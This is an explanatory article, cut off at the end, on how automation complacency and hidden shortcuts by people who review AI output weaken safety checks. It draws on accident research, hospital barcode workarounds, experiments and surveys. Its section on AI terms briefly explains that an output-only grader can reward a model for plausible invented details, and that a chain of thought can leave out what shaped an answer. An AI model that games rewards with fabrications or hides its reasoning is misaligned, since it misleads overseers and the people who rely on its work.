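# Hidden shortcuts in organisations that adopt AI: how unseen process failures become safety risks

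## What a hidden process failure is and why it matters for safety

A process failure is a required step that somebody skipped, did badly or set up wrongly, whether or not harm followed. A hidden shortcut is a process failure in which someone deliberately skips or replaces a step and the people who rely on that step do not know. Both are as old as written procedures, but they now also occur in work done with AI tools, which produce finished-looking work in seconds while the procedures around them still depend on a person checking it. Most of the terms for describing these failures come from research on accidents in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the railways.

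### A clerk, a file and a summary

In a hypothetical office that hears appeals over disability benefits, an AI tool drafts a two-page summary of each case file. The procedure requires a clerk to compare the draft with the file, correct any errors and tick a box marked "checked". An adjudicator then decides the appeal from the summary and opens the file only if something looks odd.

In the first month the clerk makes the comparison every time, which takes twenty-five minutes and turns up very little. By the fourth month the clerk spends three minutes reading the draft for sense, fixing the occasional impossible date and ticking the box. The summaries look the same as before. Checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant is called automation complacency.

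Little of the change is visible. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 2 drafts in every 100 contain an error that could alter the decision, and that a reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors by comparing each draft fully with its file but only two in ten by skimming. With full comparison, 0.2 bad summaries per hundred reach the adjudicator. With skimming, 1.6 do, eight times as many. Even with skimming, more than 98 summaries in every hundred are sound, so a manager who checked ten random summaries against their files would find nothing wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

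The outcome here is whether the summary is right, and the process is what the clerk did before ticking the box. A clerk can compare carefully and still miss an error, or skim a draft that happens to be correct and harm nobody. The psychologist James Reason writes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), that most errors have no consequences, many go unnoticed, and circumstances largely determine how bad the result is. He warns against assuming that a terrible result must come from a terrible blunder. The clerk's manager makes the opposite mistake of assuming that a harmless result must come from sound work.

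Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined from work as done. *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work as imagined as the assumptions people hold about how they or others should do a job. Work as done is what actually happens. People quickly correct assumptions about their own work because they are there when the plan goes wrong, but they rarely correct assumptions about work that others do in another place and at another time. Both the adjudicator and the manager who wrote the comparison into the procedure hold assumptions of this second kind.

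Hollnagel expects the gap never to close, because conditions keep changing. He wants managers to use it as information about the job rather than treat it as a fault in itself. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite question whether good results prove that people worked as imagined. They argue that things mostly go right because people adjust what they do to the conditions they find. Good summaries alone can't show whether the clerk's skim is a sensible adjustment. It might be, if the clerk spends the saved time on the few really difficult files. But the summaries might also be good entirely because of the tool, in which case the check adds nothing.

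### Errors, violations and latent conditions

Reason sorts human failures by intention. In a slip or a lapse, someone meant to do the right thing but the action went astray. In a mistake, the action went to plan but the plan was wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same scheme and divides violations into routine, situational and exceptional ones. All of these failures could happen in the appeals office.

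| Type | What happens | In the appeals office |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The action differs from the plan | The clerk opens the file of another claimant with the same surname |
| Lapse | The person forgets a step or loses their place | The phone rings at page 40 and the clerk resumes at page 60 |
| Mistake | The plan itself is wrong | The clerk believes a green marker means that software has already matched the facts |
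| Routine violation | Breaking the rule is the group's normal way of working | Everyone skims, and new staff learn skimming as the job |
| Situational violation | Pressure or missing equipment makes the rule hard to follow | The file system is down and forty summaries are due by noon |
| Exceptional violation | Something has gone wrong and the person knowingly takes a risk to fix it | A hearing is about to start with the wrong summary, so the clerk generates another and sends it unread |

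Few violations are malicious. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95 per cent of the workforce thought they could not finish on time if they followed every rule, and 80 per cent thought the rules existed mainly to pin blame. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter of Reason's book, explains how rules become so restrictive. After each accident somebody adds a prohibition, so fewer actions are permitted, though the job may still require the same ones. British Rail's rule book, for instance, forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Shunters stood there anyway, and some died each year, because some couplings were too short to fasten except at the moment of impact, when the buffers were most compressed.

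Reason also describes "optimising" violations, which people commit for excitement or to relieve tedium, such as drivers speeding because they enjoy it or mariners passing too close to other ships on dull voyages. Checking the fortieth draft of the day against its file is also tedious.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) distinguishes active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the work, from latent conditions, the "resident pathogens" that designers, procedure writers and senior managers leave in a system. Latent conditions may lie dormant for years. They can create pressures that provoke errors, such as understaffing or haste, or lasting weaknesses in defences, such as unworkable procedures or alarms nobody trusts.

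The appeals office could easily have both sorts. Suppose management, pleased with the new tool, raised the clerk's target from fifteen summaries a day to forty. Forty comparisons at twenty-five minutes each take nearly seventeen hours, so the clerk would have to skip most of them to meet the target, although no manager broke a rule or told anyone to skim. The software adds a lasting weakness if it accepts the tick even when the clerk hasn't opened the file.

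Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident needs holes in several slices to line up. Here the holes are a wrong draft, a clerk who skims and a hurried adjudicator. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the model assumes failures are random, and stress that accidents can happen even when every component works to its specification. The first objection matters in the office because the target that hurries the clerk also sends the adjudicator more cases, so the two holes tend to open together. It is a stronger objection to the cheese image than to the idea of latent conditions, which already allows one decision to weaken several defences.

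### Shortcuts, mistakes and steps that belong to nobody

A summary may go unchecked because of a shortcut, an honest mistake or an unclear procedure. A clerk who knows the rule but skims anyway has taken a shortcut, and it is hidden if the adjudicator believes the clerk compared the summary with the file. A clerk whose trainer never explained that "checked" means "compared with the file" has made an honest mistake. If the office's procedure requires summaries to be "checked before use" but doesn't name who checks them, the clerk and the adjudicator may each assume the other does it, and neither has skipped an assigned task. HSE lists uncertainty over roles and responsibilities among its examples of latent failures.

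These cases look alike from outside, and managers easily confuse them. HSE warns in its online guidance that people often take mistakes caused by poor training for violations. A manager who makes that error disciplines someone who needed training. Retraining doesn't help a clerk who knows the rule but has seventeen hours of work to do in a day. Neither discipline nor retraining makes anyone responsible for a step that has no owner.

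Reason reports a test of what drives deliberate rule-breaking among 182 operators on a North Sea platform. One model used four factors: how likely people thought they were to break rules, their opportunities to work another way, their confidence in their own skill, and how well the work was planned. It explained 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking. A second model, based on supervision and punishment, explained 20 per cent, and adding it to the first raised the total only to 67 per cent. The 64 per cent probably overstates how much the first model explains, since a person's own forecast of breaking rules is close to a measure of the behaviour itself. The weak result for supervision and punishment is harder to dismiss, though it comes from a single workforce.

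### How confidence and protection come apart

The link from the clerk's skim to safety is a short argument:

1. A claim that some work is safe counts on people carrying out certain steps.
2. A good-looking result does not show that anyone carried them out.
3. The people who rely on the claim mostly see results and records, and seldom the work.
4. So when people stop carrying out a step that protects against harm, confidence can stay high while protection falls.

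The first premise is easiest to see when an organisation writes its claims down. Kroll and colleagues describe an assurance case as one in which an organisation makes bounded claims about a system's safety or fitness and supports them with specified kinds of evidence. The appeals office might include a one-line version in its annual report, stating that a member of staff verifies every AI summary, with a column of ticks as the evidence.

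The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* illustrates the second and third premises. It left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized soon after leaving the harbour. In his account of violations, Reason notes that the ship ran on negative reporting, meaning that the master took the doors to be shut unless he heard otherwise. He had no direct way to see them, and managers had earlier refused to fit warning lights on the bridge because of the cost. When he heard nothing from the car deck, he therefore could not tell whether anyone had closed the doors. The clerk's tick is hardly more informative, since it appears whether the clerk made the comparison or only skimmed. Like the master, an auditor who samples only finished summaries cannot tell whether the check was done.

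Confidence in a process can rise while its failure stays hidden. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. This is one way the normalisation of deviance happens, where people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because it has not yet caused harm. After a year of skimming without a complaint, the office appears to have proof that its checks work.

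Barkett and colleagues also make the stronger claim that an organisation can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure. In the appeals office, by contrast, a protective step has stopped. Barkett and colleagues base their case that this drift is happening among AI developers on an analogy with three past disasters, and they concede that being consistent with the pattern does not prove it.

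The argument depends on the word "protects" in its fourth line, but many required steps protect nobody. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. Following a rule can also be fatal. After the first explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the galley area, which lay in the path of a later fireball. Reason writes that most of those who obeyed died, while the survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down to where they could reach a rescue boat. Workarounds, the unofficial ways people get a task done when a tool or rule gets in the way, can likewise be safe or unsafe.

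The clerk may be right that some of the comparison is wasted effort. Checking a claimant's date of birth adds little if other software already verifies it. But while the clerk keeps the change quiet, the line in the annual report is false, and nobody else can judge whether the office should drop the step or put it back. If the supplier later changes the tool and the error rate doubles, the managers will still believe that every summary gets a full comparison.

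People who keep quiet about a shortcut are not necessarily being dishonest. Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, distinguishes what people do at work from what they say or write about it. The reasons for the difference include limited knowledge of the work, difficulty in explaining technical detail, and fear of the consequences of speaking. A clerk may sincerely think that reading for sense counts as checking. A failure is hidden if the people relying on the step do not know about it, whatever the clerk's motive.

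### The AI terms

The tool in the appeals office is a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can state a false detail as fluently as a true one, so checking only that a draft makes sense catches few errors. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act as well as write. It might fetch the file, draft the summary and send it to the adjudicator, choosing each step based on the last. Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" more broadly, to mean the whole arrangement of software, people, reviews and incentives, which here includes the clerk.

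In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes behaviour that earns a higher score, or reward, more likely. This can also reward a flawed process. If the grader sees only the finished summary, a summary containing a plausible invented detail may earn as much reward as one that follows the file, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour produced the invention.

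A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Developers read it for signs of how the model reached its result. It is an imperfect record because a model can leave out something that influenced its answer.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers often run one before release. Somebody has to choose the tasks, set up the test environment, run the model and read the transcripts. A published score shows none of that work, so a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone read the transcripts.

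## How automated tools weaken checking

The clerk in the appeals office started skimming largely because the tool is usually right. If 2 in every 100 drafts contain a serious error, a clerk who fully compares fifteen drafts a day spends over six hours doing it and encounters such an error only about once every three days. Meanwhile, phone calls and late files feel more urgent than checking a summary that is probably correct. Catching an error mainly benefits the claimant, who gets a fair decision, and the adjudicator, who avoids a bad one, while the clerk gets little in return for the twenty-five minutes the comparison took.

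Automated tools can weaken checking through complacency and bias, which researchers had usually studied separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system. The review found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People show automation bias when they give the system's output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission).

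A clerk who skims a draft because three people are waiting on the phone is complacent. Automation bias is at work when the clerk reads in the file that a claimant can walk 20 metres, sees "200 metres" in the summary and leaves it, assuming the tool found a later report.

### When a check is worth the worker's time

A skipped check can be perfectly sensible from the worker's side. Suppose that a worker checks an item only if the check saves the worker more than it costs. The worker then checks when

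p × L × s > c

where p is the probability that the item contains an error, L is the total loss if the error gets through, s is the share of that loss that the worker bears, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and an undetected error takes the organisation 5,000 minutes to fix, including 500 minutes of the worker's own time. If the tool errs on 5 per cent of items, a worker who doesn't check expects to lose 0.05 × 500 = 25 minutes per item, so the 10-minute check is worthwhile for them. If the supplier then reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, the worker's expected loss falls to 5 minutes and they stop checking. The organisation as a whole still expects to lose 50 minutes per item, five times as long as a check takes.

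| Error rate of the tool | Worker's expected loss without a check | Does the worker check? | Organisation's expected cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 minutes | Yes | 10 minutes, for the check |
| 3% | 15 minutes | Yes | 10 minutes, for the check |
| 1% | 5 minutes | No | 50 minutes, from errors |
| 0.2% | 1 minute | No | 10 minutes, from errors |
| 0.1% | 30 seconds | No | 5 minutes, from errors |

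So the better tool can leave the organisation worse off. The worker stops checking once the error rate drops to 2 per cent, but the check remains worthwhile for the organisation until the rate drops to 0.2 per cent. Below that rate, the check isn't worth the time for either of them, and a manager would be wrong to insist on it.

The example assumes that a check catches every error, that correcting an error takes no time, and that every error causes the same loss. A check that catches only some errors is worth less, so the worker stops checking sooner. If checks catch 40 per cent of errors, the worker breaks even only at an error rate of 5 per cent. The rule also assumes that workers care only about their own losses, which is unfair to many of them. A clerk may hate to issue a wrongful refusal even if nobody would ever trace it to them.

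The least realistic assumption may be that the worker knows p, the tool's error rate. People have to estimate it from the errors they notice. At an error rate of 5 per cent, more than a third of workers would encounter no errors in their first 20 items. Someone who concludes that the tool is nearly perfect and starts to skim will then notice fewer of the errors that do occur, which seems to confirm the conclusion.

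### Barcode scanning in hospitals

The effort a check takes can change from hour to hour, as nurses found with barcode systems for giving medicine. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The nurse scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. A computer compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if they don't match. The nurse can override the alert, or give medicine without a scan, by recording a reason.

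The researchers watched and shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff and sat in on meetings. They also examined a month of computer logs from four hospitals, in which staff recorded giving medicine 307,698 times. They identified 15 kinds of workaround.

Several of these workarounds kept the scan but defeated its purpose. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, computer carts, clipboards and the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve. The computer accepted a scan of the copy, although it didn't confirm who was in the bed. Some nurses who needed several packets to make up a dose scanned one packet several times, assuming the others were identical. Others removed the tablets from their packaging, stuck the barcodes on a sleeve or cart and scanned them all in one motion. Where policy required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, that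 nurse sometimes did so without looking.

In other cases staff skipped a step, changed the order or silenced a warning. They recorded medicine as taken before the patient had swallowed it, muted alarms so that patients could sleep, or left the cart in the corridor and so could not see alerts. Some also stopped comparing the label with the prescription by eye, which the procedure still required, because they trusted the scanner to catch any mistake.

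Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, many of them mundane. Barcodes were crinkled, smudged, torn or covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Patients chewed their wristbands. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and some carts were too big for patients' rooms. The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only a single 40-milligram one. Emergencies and short staffing made every delay matter more. All these problems raised c in the rule, and staff who had to give medicine on time found something easier than the intended check.

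Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 per cent of the medicines they recorded and 4.2 per cent of the patients. These figures don't measure how often the check failed. An override might be harmless, as when the barcode is torn but the nurse has read the label, and the log records the reason. But the log shows a scan of a barcode on a doorjamb as an ordinary match, so the researchers needed observation and interviews to find those scans.

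The study did not measure harm to patients, and Koppel and colleagues stress that a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous. They found none that was malicious. Hospital committees routinely discussed the workarounds, so they were not secret within the hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual.

The scanners did catch mistakes. Over a later twelve months at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 alerts about possible medication errors, or nearly four in every 1,000 scans. At that rate, a nurse could do hundreds of scans without seeing the system prevent anything.

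Koppel and colleagues doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help, and argued that following the policy should nearly always be easier than working around it. Changes to equipment and hospital policies reduced several of the workarounds, but the problem continued in later systems. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) gives a first-hand account of a nurse who dealt with a smudged label by copying the medicine's details from the ordering system, so the computer would have compared the order with itself. The article also reports a new observational study that found barcode problems still widespread.

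### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tests experimentally whether a more accurate tool makes people less careful. It starts from a model much like the checking rule. A recruiter sees an algorithm's hint about a candidate and can either follow it or spend effort, C, to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, with C measured on the same scale, so the recruiter checks only when the chance that the hint is misleading exceeds C.

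The recruiter gets everything right when the algorithm is useless, by doing all the work, and also when it is perfect, by doing none. An algorithm between these extremes still makes mistakes, but it is good enough that the recruiter puts in less effort. Joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises again as the algorithm improves. The recruiter in this model bears the full loss from a wrong decision, which amounts to setting s at 1. Most employees bear less than that, so they have a reason to stop checking even earlier.

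To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. The candidates' details came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics, so the right answers were known. One group worked without AI. The others received AI recommendations that were right almost always, about 85 per cent of the time or about 75 per cent of the time, and were told which. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the main results come from the other 32.

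The clearest effect was on time. Recruiters with the 75 per cent tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 20 seconds for those without AI and 19 for those with the 85 per cent tool. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters made the right yes-or-no decision 72 per cent of the time without AI, about 74 per cent with the 85 per cent tool and about 75 per cent with the 75 per cent tool. A gap as large as the one between the two tools would occur by chance about half the time. Recruiters with the worse tool had a clearer advantage only on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, and even that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

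On average, recruiters with the 85 per cent tool would have done better to rely on it more, which is another problem with concluding that they trusted AI too much. They accepted about three-quarters of its recommendations and scored 74 per cent, when accepting all of them would have scored about 85 per cent. Recruiters with the nearly perfect tool also overruled it often enough to finish at about 85 per cent. Perhaps those with the 85 per cent tool read too little to know when to overrule it, which would fit the time they spent.

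Recruiters with the high-quality AI, the 85 per cent tool, did slightly better than those with none, though the difference was not statistically significant. Popular accounts have oversimplified this result. In a passage quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*, Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

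### Doctors with wrong advice

Recent medical experiments look specifically at cases where the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from the chatbot ChatGPT, but for half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

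Physicians who received the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Three of the six cases were the same for both groups, so the drop in scores on the altered cases was presumably about twice as large. Twenty hours of training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial doesn't show whether it helped, because everyone had received it.

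Everyone in that trial worked with AI, so it also does not show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice was worse than none. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

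Experience only partly protects people from following an automated tool's mistakes. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

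These experiments used error rates that few hospitals would accept in a working product. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the tool displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 2.3 per cent. In 477 readings, pathologists who had been wrong without the tool were right with it. Even if every wrong prediction had misled someone, the corrections would have outnumbered them about four to one. But people gradually check less when a tool is rarely wrong, and a trial cannot show how carefully the same pathologists would read after a year of using it.

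In some trials, AI help did not make doctors quicker or visibly less careful. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using the language model GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and took longer over them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary consultations. If physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should differ from those of physicians without it. A classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart barely better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they checked its output carefully, because physicians who ignored the chatbot would also have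 written notes similar to those of physicians without it.

### What changes how people check

The size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Several experiments have varied these conditions one at a time, and the effort of checking matters in most of them.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to verify answers that an AI tool had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group checked them with the full article, another with the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third with an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full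 article, but people with the explanations accepted more of the wrong answers. For complicated answers, the full article may still be safest.

The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, which made its explanations less useful for checking. It still sometimes pointed out the error. A model told to look for faults might have helped more. But many commercial tools also produce fluent justifications for their own output, and these are hard to use as a check on it.

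Explanations have had mixed results in other settings too. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when they make checking the AI's answer easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A paragraph from the source makes a simple fact easy to check, but a picture of which part of an image influenced a diagnosis may not do the same for the diagnosis. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

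Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

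When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. They did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the convincing-looking citations at random, so physicians who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have read the source more generously.

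Chanda and colleagues had the physicians commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance, since it makes people think the problem through themselves. It evidently doesn't eliminate over-reliance, and an organisation that makes every worker do the task first gives up most of the time it hoped to save.

Paying people for accuracy should make them bear a larger share of the loss. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States, who reviewed suggested greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether workers could earn a performance bonus, whether they had to correct any error they flagged, and whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong.

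The bonus had no consistent effect. The demand for corrections made checking worse, because workers accepted more of the incorrect suggestions when rejecting one meant extra work. The same might happen in an office whose software lets staff approve a draft with one click but asks for a form when they reject it. Staff might raise fewer objections even if a manager added the form to make reviews more thorough.

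The strongest predictor of performance was workers' attitude to AI, which the researchers measured a week before the task but did not manipulate. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Other differences between the two groups could explain this, so it does not prove that making people more sceptical would make them better checkers.

Even a reviewer who notices an error may leave it uncorrected. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29 per cent of those off by two. Yet they revised their own ratings in just 21 per cent of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17 per cent when the AI was right.

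Comparable evidence for software is scarce, although AI now produces a great deal of code that people are expected to review. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) notes that research has focused much more on making automated reviewers accurate than on making their comments transparent or trustworthy. It cites an estimate that developers spend more than six hours a week on code review. With that workload, reviewers are probably very tempted to approve a change that looks fine.

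## Why workers conceal how they use AI

Workers conceal their use of AI for several reasons, some unrelated to skipped checks. An analyst might conceal that a chatbot drafted a report but still verify every line. In the appeals office, everyone knows that a tool writes the summaries, but the clerk conceals having stopped comparing them with the file. Surveys of workers provide more evidence about hidden use of AI than about hidden gaps in checking.

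### What workers admit in surveys

The University of Melbourne ran the largest survey and shared its cost with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. About 32,000 of them had jobs, and the figures on misuse cover only those who used AI at work.

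The researchers asked respondents how often they had done certain things at work, from "never" to "very often", and counted everyone who gave any answer except "never". On that count, 57 per cent had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own, 66 per cent had relied on its output without evaluating it, 47 per cent had used AI in ways that "could be considered inappropriate", and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of it.

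The figures include anyone who relied on unevaluated output or used AI inappropriately even once. Excluding people who answered "rarely" leaves those who did so at least sometimes, and lowers the share from 66 to 42 per cent for unevaluated output and from 47 to 31 per cent for inappropriate use. Relying on unevaluated output is also not always a process failure. An employee who has a chatbot reword a lunch invitation and sends it unread has not skipped a required check.

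The shares are large enough that at least a fifth of these employees must have both concealed their use of AI and relied on its output without evaluating it at some time, though not necessarily in the same piece of work.

Two surveys from 2026 give lower figures for concealment. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports one by WalkMe, which sells software meant to help companies adopt AI. The other is by Atlassian, which sells software for teams.

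| Survey | Fieldwork or release | Who paid | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, in 47 countries | 57% had hidden AI use or presented its output as their own |
| WalkMe, in Lichtenberg | August 2026 | WalkMe | 2,037 working adults in the US | 32.5% had passed off AI work as their own, down from 48.7% in 2025 |
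| Atlassian | April to May 2026 | Atlassian | 1,006 knowledge workers in the US | Nearly 80% were entirely open with managers and peers |

KPMG, WalkMe and Atlassian all sell services to companies adopting AI, so each has an interest in the subject, although the Melbourne researchers ran their study independently. Differences in the surveys' questions probably matter more than who funded them. A worker who is usually open with the boss about using AI but once hid it counts as transparent in Atlassian's survey and as a concealer in the Melbourne study. The Melbourne study also covers dozens of countries, while the other two surveys cover only Americans.

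WalkMe's result is the best sign that concealment has fallen, because the company asked about it in both years. But the company also says workers are becoming "more comfortable", so some may now see AI help as ordinary and no longer regard it as "passing off". The number could then fall even if workers told their managers no more than before.

Some people also hide their AI use from surveys. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, note that estimates of AI use in a single setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. When they asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, the figure for peers was 30 percentage points higher. As KQED points out, the students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that people whose employers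 want them to use AI may instead exaggerate how much they do, and Imas agrees that context matters.

### The penalty for disclosure

Workers who admit to using AI risk looking lazy. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with more than 4,400 participants, that tested whether people expect to be judged this way and whether they are right. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

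In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool. In a second experiment, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

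The penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. In one experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers, and their own pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. All the judges were forming first impressions of strangers, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who already know each other.

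*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found, across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, that disclosing AI use reduced trust. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor dropped 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 per cent less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology.

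However, Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when a third party exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. If a worker would lose an amount of trust D by disclosing and a larger amount E by being exposed, and cares only about trust, they do better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure is below D/E. With made-up values of 16 for D and 24 for E, this threshold is two in three. The chance of exposure is probably far lower than that for a polished email that anyone could have written.

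Atlassian found the largest penalty in an experiment it ran in March and April 2026. It showed 961 full-time American knowledge workers the same email summarising a business proposal, with a note on how a colleague had produced it. When the note disclosed AI use, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the colleague "10x lazier", which is hard to interpret without the starting level, since a tenfold rise could be from 2 to 20 per cent or from 9 to 90 per cent.

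Explaining the motive helped a little. 51 per cent of participants would recommend a colleague who said they had used AI to support the team, compared with 43 per cent for one who said they had used it to save time, but both figures were lower than for colleagues who never mentioned AI. The laziness penalty almost vanished among participants whose own teams celebrate AI use. Atlassian did not assign people to those teams, so their members may differ from other participants in other ways.

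Atlassian's two results seem hard to reconcile. Nearly 80 per cent of workers say they are open about using AI, even though others judge them harshly for it. Perhaps colleagues who know someone's work judge them less harshly than strangers judge an email. Or perhaps workers are open about using AI in general but less open about how much of a particular document it wrote.

Other experiments find smaller effects. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, found that reviewers of identical computer code rated an engineer's competence 9 per cent lower when they believed the engineer had used AI. The drop was bigger for women and older workers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that news readers lost trust when a disclosure was detailed, but not when it was a single line. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often. That is a safety argument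 for disclosure, because someone who doesn't know that AI wrote a document has one less reason to check it.

The strongest evidence that the penalty changes how people work is a field experiment. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 to categorise images. Each freelancer answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. An HR specialist's ratings guided which 30 per cent would be offered more work at double the pay.

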